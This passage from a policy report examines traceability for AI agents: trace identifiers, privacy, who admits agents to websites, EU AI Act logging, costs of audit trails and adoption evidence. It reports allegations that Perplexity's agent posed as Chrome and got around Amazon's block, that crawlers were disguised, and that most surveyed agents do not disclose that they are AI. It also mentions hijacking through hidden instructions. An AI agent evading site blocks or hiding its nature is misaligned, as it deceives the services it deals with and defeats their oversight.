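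Naming people may still help. Someone whose name will be on an approval may read more carefully, and a company where nobody is responsible will probably make more mistakes. Kroll suggests making the leaders of a complex project explicitly responsible, which would give them a reason to prevent failures across the whole organisation. Unlike Maria, these leaders can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or stop the agents from spending money.

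A fair approval record would therefore include what the approver saw, how long she had, whether she could refuse and how many other requests she handled that day. If Maria approved 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, she had an average of 72 seconds for each, assuming she took no breaks. That average is weak evidence of whether she was careless, but it gives a court good reason to question the manager who set her workload.

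## What does traceability do to privacy, and who controls access?

The records that could get the traveller her refund also describe her private life. Flanagan points out that someone who visits several airline websites reveals little. Full instructions to an agent, though, may reveal that she needs a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview her employer doesn't know about. None of the companies involved necessarily needs all of this information, and resolving a dispute over the fare mostly requires the price limit.

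Suppose the traveller's assistant deals with four services to arrange the trip to Lisbon, and each keeps an accurate record of its own part:

| Service | What its record contains |
|---|---|
| Airline | Her name, and a question about carrying insulin |
| Booking agency | A limit of 200 euros |
| Her employer's calendar | A day's leave on Tuesday |
| Another company's scheduling agent | An interview at 11:00 on Tuesday |

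Anyone who combined these records could infer that a named person has diabetes, has a tight budget and is looking for a new job. Some of these inferences could be wrong, since the insulin may be for her father, but a wrong guess about someone's health can do as much damage as a correct one.

### One identifier across many services

The trace identifier that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose lets services match their records as easily as an auditor can. If the scheduling company and the airline both store "lisbon-42", a data broker that buys both logs can link the records by matching that value. The broker can then identify the passenger in the scheduling company's log even if only the airline's log contains her name.

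A trace identifier covers only one job, but an agent identifier or signing key may stay the same for years and could connect the flight with a search for cheaper housing in March and a pharmacy order in June. Flanagan worries that this would undo much of the work to limit tracking across websites. A service can recognise a visitor as an agent without learning who its user is, but the details the service requests to trust the agent may identify her.

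Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that audit data can also reveal a lot about a company's secrets once it leaves the company. The trace identifier shows that a larger job exists and roughly how big it is, the delegation chain contains a name or pseudonym for every earlier party, and the parent fields show how the job's parts are related. Over thousands of bookings, an airline could work out which wholesalers an agency uses and how much business each one handles. Companies already use similar tracing data to plan capacity and profile accounts, and attackers use it to scout their targets.

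### What each remedy costs an investigator

The simplest remedy is to give each service a different identifier. The operator keeps a secret key k and calculates the identifier for service s as

ID(s) = F(k, s)

where F is a keyed hash function. The hotel and the airline then receive unrelated values, and only someone with the key, or a saved list of the values, can connect them. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest this where services have no need to match their records. A company can protect its suppliers in a similar way by replacing the earlier part of the delegation chain with an opaque reference and keeping the full version itself.

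Both methods can leave the evidence with the main suspect, the agency. If the agency creates the reference that the airline sees, only the agency may be able to connect the airline's record to the traveller's request. An investigator could still try to match times and amounts, though this gets harder when an agency makes hundreds of bookings an hour. Separate identifiers also do little for privacy when a service already has the traveller's name or card number, as an airline does. They protect her better while she is comparing hotels than after she has booked one.

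Another option is to encrypt the trace identifier so that only a named auditor can read it. The software must produce different encrypted text for each service, because otherwise that text would itself be a shared identifier. The companies must agree on an auditor before anything goes wrong, and a court in another country would depend on that auditor's help. The links can't be recovered if the auditor loses its key, and anyone who steals the key can expose them all. A bank's fraud team also couldn't use the links to notice a hijacked agent while it was still spending.

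Storing only a hash of a conversation in a transparency log keeps the text private, but the text can't be recovered from the hash if the agency claims to have lost it. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that registering the hash also reveals that an interaction took place and when.

Short records need extra protection because outsiders can guess them. If a record contains only a price limit between 1 and 1,000 euros, anyone can hash all 1,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, but an investigator then needs the random number as well as the record.

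A trusted intermediary can also hold the identity in escrow, as Chan and colleagues suggest. An investigator then has to persuade the intermediary or a court to release it, and an intrusion may be over before either responds. Splitting the decryption key between two bodies would stop a single corrupt employee from looking up names, but it would let either body block a legitimate request.

A service may only need to know that some real person is responsible for the agent. Chan and colleagues cite 2024 work by Adler and others for this possibility. In one version, an issuer checks each person once and gives her a credential. Her device can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. If the proof also produces a pseudonym that stays the same within a site but differs between sites, a concert hall could limit each person to four tickets even if she ran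 a thousand agents. People could still sell or lend their credentials.

Such a proof helps against fake crowds, but it doesn't help a traveller who wants a refund, because it doesn't identify anyone to pursue. For purchases, a service could ask for proof that an escrow holder has the responsible party's name. The name would then stay private in the great majority of bookings, where nothing goes wrong.

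### Keeping evidence and deleting it

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. People can often demand that a company delete their data, with exceptions for data it needs for legal claims or must keep by law. Some laws require operators to retain logs. But the mere possibility of a future lawsuit is a poor reason to keep every prompt indefinitely.

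Traceability and privacy are hard to reconcile because the records that reveal the most about people are often the most useful. For example, an agent's inputs help investigators find the cause of a failure, but in the Lisbon case they might include details about the insulin and the interview.

The assistant could reduce the conflict by sending the agency less information. It could turn the traveller's request into "economy, at most 200 euros, arriving by 10:00 on Tuesday" without passing on her reasons. The agency's log would then be enough to show whether the agency had followed the instructions. Her original words would matter only if the dispute was about how her assistant had translated them. If she kept the only copy of those words, she could decide whether recovering 440 euros was worth telling a tribunal about the interview.

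Deletion also has to leave the rest of the log checkable. In the hash chain described earlier, nobody can check an entry once its contents are deleted. The agency could instead hash each record together with a random number and build the chain from those hashes. When the complaint period ended, it could delete the record and the random number. An investigator could still verify the chain and confirm that the entry had existed, but not what it contained.

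The agency and the airline also keep their own copies of the records, and a deletion request to the assistant's operator doesn't reach those copies. The companies could encrypt every copy with one key per booking and destroy that key on request, which would make all the copies unreadable at once. But the assistant's operator could then destroy evidence that the agency needed to defend itself. It would be safer to freeze deletion once any party reports a dispute, but only for the records of that booking.

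### Who decides which agents are welcome?

According to Flanagan, a service may want to identify an agent to work out who is liable, offer agents a more efficient way to do business, spot malicious requests or manage its own resources. She adds that it may also have a commercial reason, because an agent that compares prices and buys exactly what its user needs, without seeing advertisements or upgrade offers, threatens some business models. A website that can recognise agents for security purposes can also block them for commercial reasons.

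Signed web requests let a site check which operator an agent belongs to, but someone still has to decide which operators to admit. A small hotel won't investigate thousands of operators. It will probably accept the default settings of the company that delivers or protects its website, and that company's list of admitted operators then applies to many other sites too.

Cloudflare, one of the largest of these companies, introduced "signed agents" in August 2025. Operators apply to join, and Cloudflare's customers can treat listed agents differently from other automated visitors. The signatures follow an open design, so any website can check them without Cloudflare, and each site can set its own rules. Critics still see a private company becoming the web's gatekeeper. An open signature is of little use to an operator if most sites rely on a list that excludes that operator.

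That same month, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from its list of verified bots and accused it of disguising its crawlers to reach sites that had barred them. Perplexity replied that it was fetching pages to answer users' questions and that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. If a single shop misjudges an agent, the operator loses access only to that shop, but a mistake by Cloudflare could shut the operator out of a large part of the web.

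### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity also makes a browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. In October 2025, a lawyer for Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Google's Chrome browser and openly identify its agents. The letter, Kaba (2025), *Demand to Cease and Desist*, alleges that Amazon blocked Comet in August and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon sued in November.

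Amazon gave several reasons for wanting to know when it was dealing with an agent. Kaba cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet through hidden instructions or phishing, and objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. He also complained about the expense of tracking Comet and blocking it again, and argued that Comet gave customers a worse experience because it might not choose the best price and didn't offer to add a purchase to an existing delivery.

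The security argument is a good reason for disclosure. If someone found a flaw in Comet, Amazon could suspend purchases through Comet without affecting its other customers. The customer experience argument is weaker, because a customer can judge for herself whether her agent shops well. Amazon also has money at stake in what she sees. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Perplexity also argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, as Search Engine Journal reported.

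Kaba demanded in the letter that Perplexity identify its agents and respect whatever Amazon then decided about them. Identifying Comet would therefore have made it easy for Amazon to block.

The courts have so far dealt with the narrower question of whether Perplexity broke laws against computer hacking. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that it had and ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon put her order on hold and overturned it on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how these laws apply to AI agents.

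The outcome depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to navigate. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and its claim under California's equivalent failed for the same reason.

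The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

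The decision doesn't give agents a right to hide. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" and the facts before them, and noted that Amazon can still set rules for its users through its terms of service. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. An agent that runs on its operator's servers and connects to Amazon from there might fare worse in court, so the same purchase could be lawful or unlawful depending on which computer sends the request.

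Treating the user as the one who accesses the site may also shift legal risk to her. Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's article on his blog, asks in his comments there whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. He thinks it would be bad if people had to check for permission before visiting every website. But he also accepts that sites need some power to keep out attackers, and expects them to claim more than they need.

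The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity in a brief with Mozilla and others, while the News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, supported Amazon.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August decision depended on how Comet connects to Amazon, so the disputed statement could matter a great deal if it concerns that connection.

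The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that by late September Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

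Amazon would probably have refused Muse even if it had identified itself, because Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. An operator that expects a refusal has a reason to disguise its agent, and if it does, the site loses the security information it wanted. One solution would be to require large sites to admit any identified agent that meets published security conditions. Operators would have less reason to disguise their agents, but shops would lose some of their freedom to choose whom they do business with, and someone would have to judge whether the conditions were fair.

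### Small developers and people who run their own agents

A student who has written a price-comparison agent probably can't negotiate with Amazon the way Meta can, and may struggle even to get an answer from the companies that keep the lists. Open-source agents are even harder to list, because anyone can change the code. A site that trusts the original project has little reason to trust a stranger's modified copy, so it would have to assess each person who runs one.

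Signing requests can reveal more about people who run their own agents than about people who use a large company's agent. A signature from a company with a million users identifies the company and hides each user among the others. If a woman runs an agent on her own laptop and signs its requests with her own key, the signature points to her alone, and every site she visits could recognise her by it. She could use a new key for each site, but she needs a lasting key to build a reputation. Without one, every site would see an operator with no history, which is what a list of recognised agents is meant to keep out.

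People who depend on agents could suffer most from a strict list. Flanagan mentions someone who needs help navigating websites because of a disability. If her tool isn't on the list, she may be unable to use the site, and asking for an exception would require her to disclose her disability.

Anonymous tokens could help with part of this. A third party vouches for a visitor and issues tokens that a website can check but can't trace back to her. The site could then limit how many requests each token allows, which deals with overload and makes mass fraud more expensive. But the issuer decides who gets tokens, so it becomes a gatekeeper too. It would take several competing issuers to keep a refusal by one from mattering much.

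Sites could also ask for less identification when less is at stake. A hotel could follow the early suggestion to serve agents without an ID but limit how often they can make requests, at least when they only want to see prices. For a booking, it mainly needs to know that payment will arrive and that someone with the right authority agreed to it. Flanagan observes that a service can establish authority without necessarily learning who granted it. The hotel in Lisbon could therefore accept a valid permission to spend 90 euros on one night from an agent it has never heard of, and ask for the guest's name when she checks in.

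## What records does the law require, and what do they cost?

The European Union's AI Act requires logs from some AI systems, but probably not from the booking agency's agent. Its logging duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and none of those systems has to comply before December 2027. Elsewhere, few binding rules mention agents, and most of the rules that mention them are voluntary.

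### The EU's logging duties

Under the Act, a provider is a company that puts an AI system on the market, and a deployer, roughly the operator, is an organisation that uses one. Someone who uses a system privately, like the traveller, is not a deployer.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be built so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people notice when a system has become risky or changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use.

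Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless another law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

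Article 12 specifies minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must be able to record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. There is no such list for agents, and none of the three articles requires an agent identifier, a delegation chain or a hash that would reveal tampering.

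The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law in July, days before the deadline. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities, and says that keeping the old date could have raised costs significantly.

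Systems already on the market get more time. A provider that starts selling a screening agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same agent without meeting the logging duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest. Agents change often, so the exemption may not last long. But it isn't obvious whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change, and providers have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

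### A standard still in draft

The phrase "events relevant for" monitoring is vague, so technical standards are supposed to specify which events count. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

Two draft standards cover logging. The European standards committee, CEN, sent *prEN 18229-1* out for formal comment on 28 May 2026. Its international companion, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities for AI logging and a model of the information to record. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in the spring, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September.

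CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gave 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the international standard, less than six months before the first duties apply. A provider that designs its logs now has to guess what the standards will require, and it can't add missing fields to old records.

### The traveller and the job applicant

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard regards them as a strong sign of how the authorities will act.

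Suppose a hotel chain in Lisbon rents an agent that reads 2,000 job applications, ranks them and sends the best 50 to a recruiter. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the agent is high-risk. The recruiter's involvement doesn't change this, because the European Commission classifies a system by its purpose and treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. Splitting the work between one agent that reads applications and another that scores them doesn't change it either, because under the guidelines linked agents are assessed together when they serve one high-risk purpose.

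The law exempts systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless they profile people. A system that ranks applicants almost certainly does, but a separate agent that only finds a free hour for each interview could be exempt.

The list is exhaustive and doesn't include booking flights, but the traveller's assistant could still be high-risk because of how its provider advertises it. Under the draft guidelines, a system presented as useful for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently rules them out. Ruling them out in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the assistant choosing job candidates.

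| Agent | Likely classification under the draft guidelines | Logging duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Only schedules interviews, as a separate system | Not high-risk | No |
| Only books flights | Not high-risk | No |
| Does "anything you ask", with no consistent exclusions | High-risk | Yes, from December 2027 |

In the flight dispute, the assistant's provider might therefore have to keep logs, because it sells a general assistant. The booking agency would have no such duty, even though the limit changed from 200 euros to 700 there, because its agent does one harmless-looking job. Even the assistant's log might not include the price limit, since the risks Article 12 covers are mainly to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an overcharge of 440 euros is probably not one of them.

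The job applicant is better protected. The hotel chain must tell her it is using the system, appoint a competent person to oversee it, and suspend it if it appears to present a risk. She also has a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The Act gives her no right to see the log itself, although the authorities can demand it. Data protection law may entitle her to the parts about her.

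### Rules outside the AI Act

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It addresses agents much more directly than the EU's AI Act does. It advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, link that identity to someone responsible, restrict the agent's tools and monitor what it does. The framework is voluntary, as is NIST's work on agent identity in the United States.

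Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, along with applications and other personnel records. The regulations don't single out agents, but an agent that ranks job applicants fits their definition of an automated decision system.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks, which would include many that offer agents online, to keep network logs for at least six months. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that amendments in force since January added provisions on AI and extended the law's reach abroad. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform for agents, but that call doesn't by itself oblige an operator to register.

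| Rule | What it covers | Minimum retention | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Events in high-risk AI systems | Six months | Law, but the logging duties don't apply yet |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Agents' identities, permissions and actions | Left to the organisation | Voluntary |
| California's employment regulations | Data from automated employment decisions | Four years | Binding |
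| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | Six months | Binding |

A company could satisfy European, American and Chinese rules on retention by keeping its logs for the longest required period, provided that privacy law allowed it, even though Kurtz and Krawiecka call the three approaches to AI fundamentally incompatible. Deciding where to store the logs might be harder, because China restricts the export of some data.

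One older European rule does require an identifier for software. Since 2018, when an algorithm makes an investment decision for an investment firm, the firm has had to include an identifier for that algorithm in its report of the trade. The identifier must be unique to the set of code or trading strategy, and firms keep the records for five years. An AI agent that chose shares for such a firm would presumably need an identifier too, but it would identify the agent's code or strategy rather than a particular running copy.

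### What do the logs cost?

Official cost estimates for the AI Act are old and contain little about agents. In a study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that meeting the Act's main requirements would cost 29,277 euros for an AI system that costs 170,000 euros to develop. Documentation and record-keeping accounted for 4,390 euros of this, or about 2.6% of the system's development cost. Human oversight accounted for 7,764 euros, and robustness and accuracy for 10,733 euros.

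The Commission's own impact assessment put the cost lower, at 6,000 to 7,000 euros for all the requirements plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros to verify compliance. Both estimates came out before the standards existed. According to the 2026 regulation, which gives no new figure, the burden turned out heavier than expected. A company that ignores its duties as a provider or deployer risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

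Storage is a small part of the cost. Suppose an agent calls a model 1,000 times a day, and each call includes 400 kilobytes of text, about the length of a novel. Six months of complete records would take up about 73 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, storing them would cost about $1.50 a month. The hotel chain would spend far more on protecting a log that contains 2,000 people's job histories, answering those people's requests to see or delete their data, and paying someone who can understand the log when a dispute arises.

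Operators can't rely on the company that supplies the model to keep the records. In 2025 OpenAI's standard policy was to keep data sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Google kept prompts and outputs from its Gemini interface for 55 days for the same purpose. Both periods are much shorter than six months, and neither company designed these records to explain an agent's decisions. The hotel chain or its provider has to save its own copy of the model's inputs and outputs.

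The law can also override a short retention period. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because news publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the case. Its duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

### An audit trail for every share trade

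The US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows what a much more ambitious record-keeping rule can cost. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, with the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points at its lowest. Regulators took nearly five months to publish a full account of this "flash crash", partly because they had to collect and reconcile records from many exchanges and brokers. Later in May 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a single database for these records.

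The CAT took far longer to build than the SEC had hoped. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. The first contractor lost the job in 2019, brokers began reporting in 2020, and the part that holds customer information was not fully running until 2024. Computerised trading had taken over the market long before that, so the audit trail was not a precondition for it.

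The database tracks every quote, order, route and trade, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* describes with disapproval. In outline, an order moves through it like this:

1. A broker receives a customer's order, gives it a number and reports it by the next morning.
2. If the broker passes the order to another firm or an exchange, both sides report the handover.
3. The database uses the order numbers to link these reports into one history.
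4. If one side reports a handover and the other side's report is missing or doesn't match, the firms have to correct the error within a few days.

A broker's clock must also be accurate to within 50 milliseconds, so that investigators can put events at different firms in order. In the flight case, a system like this would have shown the assistant's 200 euros and the airline's 700 side by side before anyone had to ask for the logs.

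SEC staff used the CAT for their 2021 report on the surge in GameStop shares, which found that the number of accounts trading the stock in a day had risen from under 10,000 to nearly 900,000 within a month. In December 2022, the SEC accused a trader at a large asset manager and an accomplice of making about $47 million by trading ahead of the manager's orders, and credited CAT data with helping to uncover the scheme. These cases show that the database is useful, but not how many offenders would have escaped without it, because the SEC could also have asked brokers for their records, as it did before the CAT existed.

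In 2016 the SEC expected the central database of the Consolidated Audit Trail to cost between $36.5 million and $55 million a year to run. By 2025 its yearly budget was around $250 million, roughly five to seven times the forecast. The firms that report to it may together spend more than that, because the SEC's 2016 estimate for the whole industry, including brokers' own systems, was $1.7 billion a year.

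### Who pays for the CAT?

Stock exchanges and other industry bodies that regulate their own members run the CAT under the SEC's supervision. A funding plan that the SEC approved in 2023 allowed them to pass their entire share of the cost on to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck the plan down. According to Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?*, the court did so because the exchanges could pass on all their costs while keeping control of the budget, and because the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

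The ruling left the database itself intact. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had already called for a "comprehensive review", and that the exchanges had proposed to save money by leaving out some quotes from options traders. In September the SEC approved cost cuts, and Atkins said that the database "must be more efficient and cost-effective" (Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025)).

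The SEC has since approved a two-year interim plan that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange (or similar body), the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). Citadel and the association went back to court. In May 2026, the brokers' trade group SIFMA asked to file a brief supporting them (*Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026), and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also filed a brief on their side.

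SIFMA has also urged the SEC to include the CAT's cost in its funding requests to Congress, which would let legislators watch the spending more closely. An industry source in Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* suggested that some of the opposition might disappear if the SEC paid for the CAT as it does for other enforcement tools. A rule for agents could face the same opposition if large platforms designed the records and small operators paid for them.

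Other critics object to the surveillance itself. The New Civil Liberties Alliance argues in *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) that Congress never authorised the database. The July 2025 ruling concerned the funding plan and did not settle that question.

The SEC has reduced the personal information in the CAT. In 2020 it let firms leave out social security numbers, and in February 2025 it let them leave out names, addresses and years of birth too. The database could still link one person's trades at different brokers through a code, and an investigator who needed the name could ask the broker. The escrow proposed for agents' identities would work in much the same way.

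### When a required record gets used

The CAT's records are useful largely because firms have to report in one format, use linked order numbers and correct mistakes while they still remember the order. The AI Act's logging articles require none of this. The hotel chain and its provider could both comply with logs that nobody can match, for instance if the provider identifies an applicant as "candidate 8841" and the chain identifies her by her email address. Nobody has to compare the two logs until something goes wrong, so errors in both could go unnoticed for months.

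A central database of everything agents do would be a poor solution because it would be expensive and hold far more private information than a database of share trades. Regulators could get much of the benefit by leaving the records with each company but requiring companies to use a common format, give each job a shared number and answer requests within a fixed time. They could also require detailed records only for decisions that matter. The screening agent would then save all the information it used when it rejected someone, but only a brief entry when it looked up the office's opening hours.

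Companies can also keep impressive paperwork that proves little. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It would rather see records of who the reviewer was, what that person had the power to decide, what should have triggered an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

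Keeping logs for six months will often be enough for a single complaint. In Germany, for example, a rejected applicant normally has two months to raise a discrimination claim with the employer. Bias across many decisions can take much longer to notice. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs since 2017 because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In 2025 a judge let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants too. If Workday and its customers had kept logs for only six months, most of the logs of Mobley's rejections would have been gone before he sued. California's four-year retention period would have preserved many of them.

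Keeping every applicant's data for four years is a heavy burden when only a few applicants sue. A short retention period, with a freeze on deletion after a complaint, would reduce that burden, but it works only if the applicant knows that an agent screened her. The hotel chain's duty to tell her may therefore help her case as much as its duty to keep the log.

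## Has a lack of traceability held back the use of agents?

Few operators are legally required to keep records of what their agents do, and no identifier for agents works everywhere. If agents needed traceability to spread, we would therefore expect them to be spreading slowly.

Hu and colleagues argued in May 2026 that a lack of traceability has held back the use of agents, at least compared with what agents can do. They wrote that companies build agents faster than they are willing to give them authority, because they distrust systems that leave no traceable record. In one of their examples, several add-on skills for an agent each pass a safety review, but an agent that combines them breaks a regulation. Nobody reviewed the combination, and no record shows how it produced the violation. A company that expects a violation it can't trace may sensibly keep its agents away from anything important.

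People can also distrust agents because they are unreliable. An assistant that books the wrong flight one time in ten is hard to trust even if its log is perfect. Reid and colleagues observe that unreliability affects companies' willingness to use agents. They find that agents work best in software engineering, where a program can check the output and errors show up quickly, and struggle in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to check it. But programmers keep a history of every change to their code, so traceability could also explain the success of coding agents.

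Hu and colleagues also argue that testing combinations of skills benefits everyone but costs the company that does it, so each company does best by doing none unless the law requires it. An operator that was losing customers over missing provenance would have its own reason to fix the problem. Both arguments can hold if customers judge operators as a group, so that one careless operator drives customers away from all of them and a careful one gains little. In that case, only evidence from whole markets could confirm that missing provenance holds back the use of agents.

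Their evidence that openness speeds up deployment is thin. For the claim about cities and self-driving cars, they cite a psychology paper by Hurst and Sintov, which studies whether trust in the cars raises support for related policies, not how fast cities deployed them.

### Ten million personal agents

Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web, send emails and book travel, on 8 September 2026. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by 21 October. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) adds that a quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Spending in the first week was so far above expectations that Meta had to ask Stripe, its payments partner, to raise credit limits.

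Meta's chief executive gave these figures on a call with investors, so he had good reason to pick flattering ones. But the market research firm Sensor Tower had published a matching estimate earlier that week, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026).

Muse grew this quickly without a name that websites could recognise. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors, listed by name, to stay away from certain pages. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon had to rely on its conditions of use because Muse had no name to put in the file. Amazon blocked Muse twelve days after the launch, so Muse was shut out of the country's largest online shop for more than four of its first six weeks. Muse might have grown faster with access to Amazon, but it evidently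 didn't need that access to reach 10 million people.

Muse agents can still be traced, however. Meta knows which account each agent belongs to, Stripe knows who is paying, and the shop has a delivery address. So Muse shows that agents can reach millions of consumers without a common identifier, but not that they can do so without any records. Meta's and Stripe's records are private, so a shop in a dispute would have to ask the companies for them.

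According to Сизов, Zuckerberg interprets people's willingness to connect their email and calendars as trust in Muse's security. Meta also plans a version in which it can't see what users' agents are handling. That might attract more users but leave Meta with less to show an investigator, so the privacy that helps people trust an agent can also make it less traceable.

By early October OpenAI had competing personal agents, called Dots. Tools that let agents spend money have also multiplied. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted 46 published tool servers (programs that give agents new abilities) that could make payments in January 2025, and over 1,200 a year later. Many handle cryptocurrency payments, which may be impossible to reverse. So developers were building quickly in an area where a wronged customer has little recourse. But publishing a tool takes only an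 afternoon, and some of the 1,200 may have almost no users.

### How many agents identify themselves?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of products. It uses public documentation to record 45 facts about each of 30 agents, including how the agent identifies itself to websites and what it shows its users.

| Practice | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
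| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself as an ordinary Chrome-like browser | 6 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Shows users a detailed trace of actions | 10 |
| Shows only summarised reasoning | 6 |
| Offers no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

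These numbers are evidence against the strict claim, since companies launched most of these products without giving websites a reliable way to recognise them. They are weaker evidence about logs, because a trace on the user's screen isn't a record for an auditor, and an operator may keep detailed logs without mentioning them in public. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents. They asked all the companies for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments.

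The 30 products were also not chosen on popularity alone. An agent with few users could qualify because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. The selection left out agents that companies build for internal use, which may have better logs. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* confirms that the selection is a snapshot of 31 December 2025, which was too early to include Muse and Dots.

Thirty products are too few to test the claim by checking whether those that identify themselves have more users. The only one that signed its requests came from OpenAI, which already had a huge audience and could afford the engineering, so the signature could as easily be a result of the product's success as a cause of it.

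### What the company surveys can show

Hu and colleagues cite surveys as evidence both that agents face an adoption bottleneck and that adoption is rapid. The surveys can seem to support both claims because they use loosely worded questions and sample different people.

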